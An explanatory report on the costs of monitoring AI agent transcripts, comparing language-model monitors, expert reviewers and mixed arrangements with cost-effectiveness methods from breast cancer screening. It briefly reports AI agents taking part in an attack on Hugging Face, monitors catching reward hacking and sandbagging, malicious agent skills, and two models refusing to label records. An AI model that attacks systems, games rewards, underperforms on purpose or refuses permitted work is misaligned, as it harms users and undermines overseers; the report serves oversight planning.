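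Automated reading becomes expensive when records are very long. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and used roughly $400,000 of credits for running AI models. That is about $300 per transcript, or some 6,000 times the invented monitor's price per session, though the credits also paid for analysing the messages and for experiments. METR received the credits free, so its accounts would not show this cost.

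Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments by which companies price language models. A transcript of one million tokens has about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 such transcripts would take 65,000 hours and cost $6.5 million at $100 an hour. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI. They left much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable", and they warn that the agents may have made errors the team did not catch.

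When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, looked for cheating in its tests of AI models, it considered manual review of every transcript infeasible and used language models as reviewers.

### The six arrangements

In the invented example, the monthly cost of each arrangement is $25 per expert reading, plus $5,000 if it uses the monitor. These figures leave out fixed costs and the cost of handling false alarms. The last column shows the monthly cost divided by the number of harmful sessions caught.

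| Arrangement | Cost per month | Harmful sessions caught | Average cost per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | $5,000 | 150 | $33 |
| Experts confirm each of the monitor's flags | $33,700 | 135 | $250 |
| Experts read a random 5%, no monitor | $125,000 | 9 | $13,889 |
| Targeted review | $130,000 | 163.5 | $795 |
| Experts read everything, no monitor | $2,500,000 | 180 | $13,889 |
| Both read everything, either flag counts | $2,505,000 | 195 | $12,846 |

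The monitor's fixed costs would add the same amount to each of the four arrangements that use it, so they don't affect the choice among those four. But they narrow the monitor's price advantage over the two arrangements that rely on experts alone.

### Adding the cost of false alarms

The cost of handling false alarms can change which arrangement is cheapest. For example, if an investigator needs an hour, at $100, to confirm that a flagged session was harmless, each false alarm adds $100 to the total cost.

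| Arrangement | False alarms | Cost of handling them | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 998 | $99,800 | $104,800 |
| Experts confirm each of the monitor's flags | 20 | $2,000 | $35,700 |
| Experts read a random 5%, no monitor | 100 | $10,000 | $135,000 |
| Targeted review | 1,096 | $109,600 | $239,600 |
| Experts read everything, no monitor | 1,996 | $199,600 | $2,699,600 |
| Both read everything, either flag counts | 2,974 | $297,400 | $2,802,400 |

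The monitor alone now costs almost three times as much as having experts confirm its flags. The experts' check costs $28,700 and removes 978 false alarms, so it saves money if each false alarm costs more than about $29 to handle. The check also loses 15 detections, and this total does not count that loss as a cost.

A less strict threshold makes the burden much heavier. Hall and Thompson tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on the same task METR had given its monitors, using the labelled records in MALT. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. A year earlier, METR's best monitors had caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging, so monitors have barely improved at detecting sandbagging.

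If the invented company had a monitor that caught 80% of harmful sessions at a 5% false-alarm rate, it would catch 160 a month and raise 4,990 false alarms. The company would still pay the same amount for the model to read the sessions, but handling the false alarms would cost $499,000, about 100 times as much. This monitor would catch ten more harmful sessions a month than the present one, and each extra detection would cost about $40,000 in investigators' time.

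Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They conclude that the models they tested are not feasible where catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. Those estimates are less reliable when harm is rare. With 0.2% of sessions harmful, the monitor in this example would flag 5.15% of all sessions, compared with 5% if none were harmful. If the company misjudged the false-alarm rate by 0.15 percentage points, it could report twice the true amount of harm, or none.

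Two of the models Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label any of the records. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have solved this, but they kept close to METR's wording so the results would be comparable. A company that switches its monitor to a newer model may have to pay for similar changes to its prompt.

### Why the average cost per detection misleads

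Average cost per detection favours a monitor or reviewer that catches a few easy cases and misses the rest. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors of malicious skills in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. Skills are packages of instructions and code that users download from websites called hubs to extend what an agent can do. One detector, ClawHub-Mod, applies fixed rules without a language model. It took 0.05 seconds per skill, incurred no model charges and raised no false alarms on 591 harmless skills. Its average cost per detection was close to zero, but it missed 820 of the 886 malicious skills.

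The average can also be the same for arrangements that protect the company to very different degrees. Experts who read a random 5% of sessions catch nine harmful ones a month and experts who read everything catch 180, yet both average $13,889 per detection. For experts reading at random, the average is

price per reading ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity) = $25 ÷ (0.002 × 0.9)

Coverage does not appear in this formula, so the average says nothing about how much harm the experts never look at.

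Prevalence does affect the average cost per detection. If the company's agent did harm in 100 sessions a month instead of 200, the monitor's average would double from $33 to $67, even though the monitor hadn't changed. A manager who judged the monitor by that figure would conclude that it had become less efficient.

The company also can't use an average to work out what one more detection would cost. The monitor catches 150 harmful sessions at an average of $33 each, but the company can't catch the other 50 at that price. To catch more, it would have to change the monitor's threshold, buy a better monitor or pay experts to read sessions.

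### The cost of the next detection

The incremental cost per detection is the extra cost of one arrangement over the next cheaper one worth considering, divided by its extra detections. If the company's only alternatives were the monitor alone and experts reading everything, it would be

($2,500,000 − $5,000) ÷ (180 − 150) = $83,167

The company would therefore pay about $83,000 for each harmful session that experts catch beyond the monitor's total. This is six times the experts' average cost of $13,889 per detection, because most of their detections only match the total that the monitor catches for $5,000. Including false alarms at $100 each raises the figure only to about $86,500.

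The cost per extra detection is very sensitive to the two miss rates, because the extra detections are a small difference between two larger numbers. If experts catch 95% of harmful sessions instead of 90%, each extra detection costs about $62,000. If they catch 85%, it costs about $125,000. If they catch 75%, as they might if their miss rate rose at work as much as the radiologists' did, there are no extra detections and the figure is undefined. An error of a few percentage points in the experts' measured miss rate would change this figure more than any plausible error in the monitor's price.

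The cost per detection also depends on which arrangement comes next in order of cost. Targeted review costs more than the monitor alone and less than having experts review everything, so the company would not pay $83,000 per detection if it already had targeted review. Before calculating the figure for each step, the company has to remove any dominated arrangement, meaning one that is no better than another on any criterion and worse on at least one.

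### Paying more for a detector or a person

Spending more on a monitor does not reliably increase detections. Yang, Ying and colleagues ran four of their detectors with three language models each, at costs from $0.0004 to $0.55 per skill. The cheapest of the 12 combinations caught 95.1% of the malicious skills, more than any other, while the most expensive caught 86.1%. Combinations that used more tokens tended to have slightly lower F1 scores (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of flags that are correct), with a rank correlation of −0.23. With only 12 combinations, a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that using more tokens improved the results.

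A single detector's F1 can fall, though, even when it catches more malicious skills. The detector skill-vetter cost $0.001 per skill with Qwen3.6, a small open model, and $0.51 with GPT-5.4, which used nearly twice as many tokens. Switching to GPT-5.4 lowered the miss rate from 7.0% to 5.4% but raised the false-alarm rate from 6.3% to 30.8%, so F1 fell from 0.943 to 0.879. On the test set, GPT-5.4 caught 16 more malicious skills for about $745 more, or $47 per extra detection, not counting the cost of handling 145 extra false alarms.

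That price would be much higher in an actual hub, where malicious skills are much rarer than the 60% in the test set. Yang, Ying and colleagues cite an analysis of 98,380 public skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. At that prevalence and with the same error rates, using GPT-5.4 on 100,000 skills would catch two or three more malicious ones and cost about $50,000 more. Each extra detection would cost about $20,000, and the hub would also have about 24,500 more false alarms.

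Using people instead of a model can also bring benefits other than detections. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by employees of the advertising-technology company Zefr, compared professional reviewers with six models on 1,500 online videos. The task was to find content that advertisers might want to avoid, such as drugs, violence or videos made for children. The table compares the reviewers with three of the models.

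| Reader | Cost for 1,500 videos | Risky videos caught | Share of flags that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | $974 | 97% | 98% | 0.98 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | $56 | 98% | 84% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | $419 | 83% | 94% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $25 | 85% | 92% | 0.88 |

The reviewers had the highest F1 and cost 39 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, the cheapest model. They caught about 100 more of the 823 risky videos than GPT-4o-mini did, at roughly $10 for each extra detection. They cost $918 more than Gemini-2.0-Flash and caught no more risky videos, but they raised roughly 15 false alarms instead of 150. The incremental cost per detection leaves out this benefit, which cost about $7 for each false alarm avoided.

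The comparison probably favors the human reviewers. Levi and colleagues scored the models against the reviewers' own labels, and a senior colleague measured the reviewers' accuracy by checking a sample of their reviews. The cost given for the reviewers is also too low for a full comparison, because it is only their reviewing time multiplied by an hourly wage. It leaves out recruitment, training and management, as well as the harm to reviewers from watching disturbing material, which Levi and colleagues mention as a drawback of human moderation.

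## Ruling out options and finding the real trade-offs

The company can reject dominated arrangements without putting a price on a missed detection, because no price would make them the better choice. Health economists have a standard procedure for ruling out such options, which also rules out any option that a mixture of two others would beat.

### The procedure

The company plots each arrangement as a point, with the number of harmful sessions caught on the horizontal axis and the cost on the vertical axis. On such a plot, as *Cost-effectiveness of early detection of breast cancer in Catalonia (Spain)* explains, a dominated option lies above and to the left of the options that beat it. The company then works through the arrangements in order of cost:

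1. Strike out every dominated arrangement.
2. Calculate the incremental cost per detection from each remaining arrangement to the next.
3. If an arrangement's incremental cost is higher than that of the next one up, strike it out, because a mixture of the arrangements on either side of it would catch as much for less. This is called extended dominance.
4. Recalculate the incremental costs, and repeat until they rise at every step.

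The remaining arrangements form the cost-detection frontier. The slope of the line between two neighbouring arrangements is the cost of each extra detection.

*Optimization of Elderly Influenza and Pneumococcal Immunization Programs in Beijing, China* follows the same steps and warns against comparing every option with one common reference. Having both the monitor and the experts read everything costs $55,556 per extra detection compared with the monitor alone, but $75,397 compared with targeted review.

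### The six arrangements

Using the monitor alone costs less and catches more than either having experts confirm each flag or having them read a random 5% of sessions.

Targeted review costs $125,000 more than the monitor alone and catches 13.5 more sessions, or $9,259 per extra detection. Moving from targeted review to having experts read everything would cost $143,636 per extra detection. Adding the monitor to those experts would then catch 15 more sessions for $5,000, or $333 each. A company willing to pay $143,636 for one detection would also pay $333 for the next, so it would not choose experts alone.

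Suppose the monitor reads every session, and experts read all sessions with production access and a random 52% of the rest. Together they catch 180 harmful sessions, as many as experts reading everything, for $1.37 million instead of $2.5 million. Having experts read everything would therefore waste $1.13 million.

| Arrangement | Cost per month | Harmful sessions caught | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
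| Monitor alone | $5,000 | 150 | On the frontier |
| Experts confirm each of the monitor's flags | $33,700 | 135 | Dominated |
| Experts read a random 5%, no monitor | $125,000 | 9 | Dominated |
| Targeted review | $130,000 | 163.5 | On the frontier, at $9,259 per extra detection |
| Experts read everything, no monitor | $2,500,000 | 180 | Struck out by extended dominance |
| Both read everything, either flag counts | $2,505,000 | 195 | On the frontier, at $75,397 per extra detection |

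Extended dominance rules out an option only if the mixture that beats it is possible. The company can mix arrangements because it can choose at random which sessions its experts read. A hospital that has to offer every patient the same test can't mix tests, so it should keep an option that is worse only than a mixture.

The frontier also depends on which arrangements the company lists. If 40 of the monitor's 50 misses are among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions, as in an earlier example, having experts read those sessions brings the total to 186 for the same $130,000. That arrangement would dominate both targeted review and having experts read everything.

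The measure on the horizontal axis matters just as much. *Cost-effectiveness of different strategies for diagnosis of uncomplicated urinary tract infections* plots accuracy, the share of women each strategy classifies correctly. On that measure, no review at all would dominate five of the company's six arrangements. Only the arrangement in which experts confirm the monitor's flags would score higher.

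### Counting false alarms

Having experts confirm each flag removes 978 of the monitor's 998 false alarms, but it looks like a poor choice when the company counts only cost and detections. The company can include the reduction in false alarms in its comparison in two ways.

An organization that knows what a false alarm costs to handle can add that to the cost of each arrangement. At $100 per false alarm, the figure used in the earlier table, the cheapest arrangement is having experts confirm the monitor's flags. Using the monitor alone catches 15 more sessions, at $4,607 each. Moving from the monitor alone to targeted review costs $9,985 per extra detection, and moving from there to having both read everything costs $81,359 per extra detection. All four arrangements are on the frontier.

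The monitor alone is no longer on the frontier if a false alarm costs more than about $193, because a mixture of confirming flags and targeted review then catches 150 sessions for less. The monitor's reading cost is low, but at that price the company would spend almost $193,000 a month investigating its false alarms.

If the company can't put a price on a false alarm, it can treat the number of false alarms as a third criterion for dominance. Confirming flags then can't be ruled out, because it raises the fewest false alarms. The monitor alone no longer dominates the random 5% sample, which raises only 100 false alarms, but confirming flags does, because it is better on all three criteria.

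With three criteria, having experts read everything also can't be ruled out. The experts raise 1,996 false alarms, while the mixture that catches 180 sessions for $1.37 million raises about 2,080. The experts cost about $1.1 million more than the mixture and avoid 84 false alarms, which is more than $13,000 per false alarm avoided. Adding criteria makes it harder to rule anything out, so the company should also check how much extra it would pay for the advantage that keeps an arrangement on the list.

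### Dominance between ROC curves

We can compare monitors' ROC curves in a similar way. If one monitor's curve lies above another's at every false-alarm rate, it is the better choice however serious a miss or a false alarm is. If the curves cross, each monitor is better under some conditions.

In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett compared several machine-learning methods on ten datasets and found only one dataset where a single method had the best curve everywhere. They also cite an earlier study of six medical datasets, which found no such case.

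They recommend drawing the convex hull, the tightest outward-bulging line around all the curves and the two corners where a monitor flags nothing or everything. A monitor whose curve never touches the upper edge of the hull can't have the lowest expected cost of errors, even if no single rival's curve lies above it throughout. As with extended dominance, a mixture of two other monitors would do at least as well.

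The company's present monitor catches 75% of harmful sessions at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the vendor's catches 95% at 10%. Both points are on the hull. If the company sent each session to one of the two monitors at random, with equal probability, it would catch 85% at a 5.5% false-alarm rate. At that rate, the present monitor alone would catch about 76% and the vendor's about 68%, assuming straight lines between the known points on their curves, so the mixture catches more than either. Provost and Fawcett show that the same method finds the best set of flags when staff can handle only a fixed number.

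Which point on the hull is best depends on prevalence and on the cost of each error. Two points are equally good when the slope of the line between them is

(cost of a false alarm × share of items that are harmless) ÷ (cost of a miss × share that are harmful)

The vendor's monitor would catch 40 more harmful sessions a month than the present one but raise 8,982 more false alarms. If each false alarm costs $100, the two monitors are equally good when a missed harmful session costs about $22,500.

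This calculation leaves out the cost of reading the sessions. That doesn't matter if both monitors cost a few cents a session, but it can reverse the result when experts are among the options. Expert review of every session is on the ROC hull, and the monitor alone is below it. Mixing expert review of every session with expert confirmation of flags would catch 157 sessions, compared with the monitor's 150, for the same 998 false alarms. The monitor alone is on the cost-detection frontier, but expert review of every session is not, because the reading costs $2.5 million a month. The ROC hull is therefore useful for choosing between monitors of similar price or setting their thresholds, but not for deciding how much expert review to buy.

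### Breast screening in the UK

In the UK, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, compared this practice with using one radiologist and an AI system, the AI system alone, and two radiologists plus the AI system.

Hill and Roadevin simulated women from their first invitation at age 50 until death, with screening every three years up to age 71. For each woman, the model randomly determines whether she develops cancer, when a mammogram could first show it, when it would cause symptoms, and whether she attends each appointment. Cancers found at screening tend to be at an earlier stage, which affects her survival, risk of recurrence and treatment costs. Each run follows 100,000 women, and they made 2,000 runs with different inputs.

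They measured health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as less. They discounted both costs and QALYs by 3.5% a year, so later ones count for less.

#### The trial behind the accuracy figures

The accuracy figures for AI come from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and the AI system separately read mammograms from 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. This design let the researchers work out what each combination of readers would have found.

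| Initial readers | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists (standard) | 250 | 1,629 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,556 |
| AI alone | 246 | 861 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1,716 |

One radiologist plus the AI did better than two radiologists on both counts, with 11 more cancers found and 73 fewer recalls. They sent 868 more mammograms to the discussion but needed 55,581 fewer initial readings by radiologists. Choosing between the AI alone and two radiologists involves a trade-off, because the AI found four fewer cancers but caused 768 fewer recalls.

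"AI alone" is a misleading name for the company's purposes. The AI flagged 3,162 mammograms, but radiologists discussed them and recalled only 861 of those women. The setup is therefore closer to having experts confirm each of the monitor's flags than to using the monitor alone. The discussions might also go differently if only the AI had read the mammograms beforehand. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists were quicker to dismiss an AI flag when they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious.

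Only women with a positive reading had further tests, so the trial can't show what share of all cancers any combination found. Hill and Roadevin therefore applied the relative differences between the combinations to UK figures for double reading, separately by age and breast density.

#### Costs, QALYs and deaths

The costs below are lifetime costs per woman and include cancer treatment. One human reading costs £25.11, while the AI costs £5.91 per screen, including its licence, computer systems and oversight.

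| Initial readers | Cost per woman | QALYs gained per woman over standard (95% interval) | Cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | £7,508 | 0.00009 (−0.00077 to 0.00094) | 1,535 |
| One radiologist and AI | £7,637 | 0.00019 (0.00015 to 0.00022) | 1,506 |
| Two radiologists (standard) | £7,668 | – | 1,545 |
| Two radiologists and AI | £7,741 | 0.00023 (0.00019 to 0.00027) | 1,491 |

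On these averages, the AI alone dominates standard double reading. It saves about £160 per woman, improves health very slightly and leads to ten fewer deaths per 100,000 women. Pairing one radiologist with the AI also dominates double reading, so double reading can be ruled out.

The remaining three options trade off cost against cancer deaths. Using the AI alone instead of one radiologist with the AI saves about £128 per woman, or £12.8 million for 100,000 women, but 29 more of them die of cancer. Keeping the radiologist therefore costs about £443,000 per death averted. Adding a second radiologist averts another 15 deaths, at about £692,000 each. These figures are rough because the costs are discounted and the deaths are not.

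Hill and Roadevin compare each alternative only with standard care, so they report neither of these costs. By that comparison, two radiologists and the AI cost £317,423 per QALY. But standard care is dominated, so that option should be compared with one radiologist and the AI. On the rounded figures, adding the second radiologist then costs about £2.6 million per QALY, eight times as much.

To choose between the options, Hill and Roadevin use net monetary benefit:

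net monetary benefit = QALYs × value of one QALY − cost

At £20,000 per QALY, the threshold from UK guidance, the AI alone has the highest net benefit. Adding a radiologist gains 0.0001 QALYs per woman, worth £2, and costs £128 per woman. The comparison may look quite different to someone who thinks of it as a difference of 29 deaths, but those deaths correspond to only about ten QALYs in the model, partly because discounting shrinks benefits that arrive decades after the first screening.

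#### What "dominant" means when the health gain is uncertain

Hill and Roadevin call the AI alone dominant over standard care, but the interval for its health effect runs from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs per woman to a gain of 0.00094. If that interval describes a roughly normal spread across the simulation runs, the AI alone reduced health in about four runs out of ten. It would be more accurate to say that the AI alone is cheaper and could either improve or worsen health.

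Another reason for caution is that the AI alone found four fewer cancers than two radiologists in the trial, but finds more at screening in the model (4,698 compared with 4,621). Adjusting for age and breast density may explain the reversal. The difference of four cancers could also be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show which is better at finding cancer.

At £20,000 per QALY, the AI alone remains better value than standard care despite this uncertainty. Even a loss of 0.00077 QALYs per woman would be worth only about £15, far less than the £160 saved. Hill and Roadevin found that the AI alone had the highest net benefit in every run at that value, and it still ranked first when they doubled the cost of the AI. This conclusion depends on the size of the saving and the value placed on a QALY, not on dominance.

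Other models give different results for the AI. Lyth and colleagues found that AI-supported reading dominated double reading in Sweden, but they cite an earlier British model in which replacing one radiologist with AI saved money and lost QALYs. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, the AI alone missed fewer cancers than double reading (85 compared with 144) but raised 4,097 false alarms and cost more overall. The AI alone was therefore cheap with a doubtful health gain in the UK, but expensive with a clear gain in Singapore. A company can't assume that a monitor will be in the same place on its frontier as it was on someone else's.

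### How often an arrangement stays on the frontier

A frontier drawn from single estimates can hide how uncertain they are. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis addresses this by repeating the calculation many times, each time drawing every input at random from a range of plausible values. Analysts can then count how often each option is on the frontier.

In *Comparative cost-effectiveness of cross-sectional imaging strategies*, Low (2026) did this for five ways of scanning dogs with suspected slipped discs. Giving every dog an MRI was on the frontier in only 3.1% of 1,000 simulations. Starting with a CT scan and adding an MRI only if the CT was inconclusive was on it in 96.9%, and a similar strategy with a contrast scan as the second step was on it in 92.7%. These percentages partly reflect how much uncertainty Low assumed. For example, Low let every price vary by the same proportion instead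 of estimating the variation in each.

Low also describes a CT scan alone as strictly dominated. This can't be right, because his definition requires a dominated option to cost more than another, and the CT scan alone is the cheapest of the five. His results show it as the option most likely to be best when a correct diagnosis is worth less than £728. The cheapest option always belongs on the frontier unless another costs the same and does better.

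The company can do a simple version by hand. Suppose it is unsure what a false alarm costs and thinks any amount from $50 to $250 is equally likely. The results below hold every other input fixed.

| Arrangement | Share of draws in which it is on the frontier |
|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 71% |
| Experts confirm each of the monitor's flags | 100% |
| Experts read a random 5%, no monitor | 0% |
| Targeted review | 100% |
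| Experts read everything, no monitor | 0% |
| Both read everything, either flag counts | 100% |

The monitor alone is ruled out whenever a false alarm costs more than $193. A full analysis would also vary the miss rates, the overlap between the monitor's misses and the experts', the number of harmful sessions and the price of a reading. Each draw has to use the same values for all six arrangements. If one draw set the monitor's sensitivity at 80% for one arrangement and 70% for another, the first could appear better only because its monitor was assumed to be more sensitive.

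Some of the earlier results would hold up well in such an analysis. If false alarms cost nothing, targeted review stays on the frontier as long as the 5% of sessions that experts read contain more than 5% of the monitor's misses. In the example they contain 30%, so targeted review would stay there even if the company were badly wrong about where harm occurs. If the experts caught only 75% of harmful sessions on the job instead of 90%, the same three arrangements would remain on the frontier, but the cost per extra detection would rise to about $11,100 for targeted review and $90,500 for having both read everything.

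If the monitor caught nothing that the experts missed, experts alone would replace the combination of the two on the frontier. But the monitor costs so little to run that catching one extra session every two years would justify it.

The share of draws in which an arrangement is on the frontier doesn't show how much the company would lose by choosing it in the other draws. Using the monitor alone is off the frontier in 29% of the draws, but even when a false alarm costs $250, this arrangement costs only about 10% more than the mixture that beats it. Bilcke and Beutels (2022), in *Generating, Presenting, and Interpreting Cost-Effectiveness Results in the Context of Uncertainty*, warn against a related mistake, choosing the option that is most often the best. They recommend comparing average net benefit across all the draws, because an option that is usually slightly better than the others may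 occasionally be much worse. To calculate net benefit, however, the company needs a value for each detection.

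## Choosing when a missed detection has no agreed price

A rough value for each detection is often enough to choose an arrangement. The company may only need to know whether the value is above or below a few particular figures.

### Break-even prices

The break-even price between two arrangements is the value of one avoided miss at which they are equally good. It equals the incremental cost per detection of moving from the cheaper arrangement to the more expensive one. If false alarms cost nothing, the company's frontier has three arrangements and therefore two break-even prices.

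| Value of avoiding one miss | Best arrangement |
|---|---|
| Less than about $9,300 | Monitor alone |
| $9,300 to $75,400 | Targeted review |
| More than $75,400 | Both read everything, either flag counts |

If a manager puts the cost of a missed detection at $20,000 and a colleague puts it at $60,000, they don't have to agree on a figure, because targeted review is the best choice at both.

Some people find it easier to judge a frequency than an average. Suppose most misses do no damage and the rest cost $1 million each. Targeted review is then worth its cost if at least one miss in 108 does damage. Having both read everything is worth its cost if at least one in 13 does.

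A detection is usually worth less than the damage the session causes, because the company's readers see only finished sessions. If a flag typically prevents 40% of the damage, the average missed session would have to cause about $188,000 of damage, not $75,400, to justify having both read everything.

Break-even prices are only as reliable as the detection counts behind them. The $9,300 figure assumes that 60 of the 200 harmful sessions have production access. If only 20 do, the experts in targeted review add 4.5 detections instead of 13.5, and the break-even price rises to about $27,800. The method also can't determine which option to choose when plausible prices for a missed detection lie on both sides of a break-even price.

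### The harm ratio and net benefit

The harm from a false alarm can be as hard to price as a miss, for example when staff suspend an innocent user's account. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to weigh the two errors against each other without pricing either. They start from the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a patient would choose treatment.

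Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At a threshold of p, the net benefit of a test is

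net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence) × p ÷ (1 − p)

In an invented study, 10% of the men have dangerous cancer, and the test has a sensitivity of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. At the doctor's threshold, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.01, or 0.03, which is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving every man a biopsy has a net benefit of zero at the same threshold.

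Suppose the company's staff would investigate at most 101 flagged sessions to find one that was harmful. They would then accept up to 100 false alarms for one detection, so they are treating a false alarm as a hundredth as bad as a miss.

| Arrangement | Harmful sessions caught | False alarms | Net detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 150 | 998 | 140.0 |
| Targeted review | 163.5 | 1,096 | 152.5 |
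| Both read everything, either flag counts | 195 | 2,974 | 165.3 |

The first break-even price rises slightly, to about $10,000 per net detection, but the second rises from $75,400 to about $187,000. Having both read everything catches 31.5 more harmful sessions than targeted review but raises 1,878 more false alarms, which cancel out 18.8 of those detections. If the staff thought a miss was less than 60 times as bad as a false alarm, the extra false alarms would outweigh the extra detections even if expert review were free.

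A company that uses a harm ratio has to decide what the ratio covers. If it already includes the investigators' time, adding $100 per false alarm to the bill would count that time twice.

Net benefit also leaves out the cost of reading the sessions. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients it would be worth testing to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtracting the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. Moving from targeted review to having both read everything takes 95,000 more expert readings and gains 12.7 net detections, so the company would have to accept about 7,470 readings per harmful session found. Those readings cost $187,000 at $25 each, so choosing a maximum number of readings is the same as setting a price in dollars.

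Vickers and colleagues argue that people who can't state a threshold can't use a prediction to make a decision, because they wouldn't know whether a 40% risk was high or low. But they accept a range of thresholds. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, and an option is a safe choice if it is best across the whole reasonable range. For prostate biopsies, they end the range at 20% because they think no reasonable patient would need a higher risk before agreeing to one.

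The reasonable range of thresholds depends on what follows a false alarm. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* evaluates a model that classifies cell samples, where a positive result leads to expert review or a tissue test. It uses thresholds from 5%, where a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, to 30%, where it counts as 2.3 times as bad. The company couldn't use those ratios, because a false alarm about an agent session usually takes up an hour of someone's time.

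Vickers and colleagues also argue that statistical significance should not decide between two reasonable options. Someone hurrying home should take the bus route that has averaged 30 minutes over the one that has averaged 35, even if the difference is not statistically significant. By this reasoning, a company that has to choose an arrangement now should base the choice on its best estimates of the miss rates, and use the intervals around them to decide whether more testing is worthwhile.

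### Ranges of cost ratios

Provost and Fawcett point out that error costs and prevalence are seldom known precisely and often change. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, developed a plot that covers every combination of the two. The horizontal axis combines prevalence with the costs of the two errors:

x = (prevalence × cost of a miss) ÷ (prevalence × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × cost of a false alarm)

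The vertical axis is the expected cost of errors, as a fraction of the cost of getting every item wrong:

y = miss rate × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

A monitor with a fixed threshold is a straight line on this plot. The company's present monitor runs from 0.01 on the left to 0.25 on the right, and the vendor's monitor, at its 10% false-alarm setting, runs from 0.10 to 0.05. The lines cross at x = 0.31. At the company's prevalence of 0.2%, this crossing corresponds to a miss being about 225 times as bad as a false alarm, the same ratio found earlier from the ROC hull. The present monitor is better below that ratio and the vendor's above it. If harm became twice as common, the lines would still cross at x = 0.31, but the corresponding ratio would fall to about 112.

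The plot also shows when a monitor is worse than no monitor. The company's monitor is better than flagging nothing only if a miss is more than 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and better than flagging everything only if a miss is less than about 2,000 times as bad. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced a published comparison of learning methods on sonar data. At two of the four cost ratios used in the original, putting every case in the same class would have done better than those methods.

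A cost curve can't show absolute costs. It looks the same whether a miss costs $2,000 and a false alarm $10, or a miss costs $200,000 and a false alarm $1,000, so it can't be used to decide how much expert review to buy, and neither can the ROC hull.

Adams and Hand (1999), in *Comparing classifiers when the misallocation costs are uncertain*, ask experts for the lowest, highest and most likely ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error. In their experience, experts can usually provide all three. They turn the answers into a triangular probability distribution and calculate the chance that each of two classifiers is cheaper. Their index is the difference between the two chances, so it runs from −1 to 1.

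Adams and Hand tried their index on diabetes data from 768 people. A neural network had a slightly higher AUC than a simpler statistical method (0.7793 compared with 0.7781). But the simpler method is better whenever missing a case of diabetes is 4 to 10 times as bad as a false alarm, so the index gives it the largest possible advantage over that range. Adams and Hand chose the range themselves as an illustration. For two banking examples, they worked out the ranges with bankers.

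When harm is rare, the result can depend heavily on how the analyst draws the triangle. Suppose the company's staff are sure that a miss is between 50 and 500 times as bad as a false alarm, and think 100 is most likely. Adams and Hand draw the triangle over the cost of a miss as a share of the two costs combined, which gives the vendor's monitor a 4% chance of being better. Drawing it over the ratio of the two costs gives 42%. Adams and Hand consider this choice unimportant because people's beliefs about costs are too vague to favor one shape over another. In this example the present monitor is ahead either way, but a manager might well react differently to 4% and 42%.

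Their index also doesn't measure how much better one option is than the other. When the triangle is used to weight the ratio, the present monitor's average advantage is equivalent to only about 315 false alarms a month, so the two options are almost equally good.

### A screening decision that depends on the threshold

*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* shows how the preferred option can depend on the value placed on health. It models 10,000 women over 50 years and compares double reading by two radiologists with the AI alone and with one radiologist using the AI. One radiologist with the AI saves S$316,000 and gains 15.9 quality-adjusted life years compared with double reading, so it is the better of those two options at any value placed on health.

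The remaining choice is between the AI alone and the AI with a radiologist. The AI alone costs S$1.67 million more and gains 56.1 more QALYs, or about S$29,700 per QALY. The researchers report a lower figure, S$18,743, because they compare the AI alone with double reading, which is dominated. In their simulations, the AI with a radiologist was most likely to be the best option when a QALY was worth less than about S$30,000, and the AI alone was most likely to be best when a QALY was worth more than S$35,000 to S$40,000.

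The researchers set their own threshold at S$50,000 per QALY. At that value, the AI alone has a net benefit about S$1.14 million higher, yet they recommend keeping the radiologist. They cite the false alarms, concerns about trust and accountability, and surveys in which people preferred AI-assisted screening to fully automated screening.

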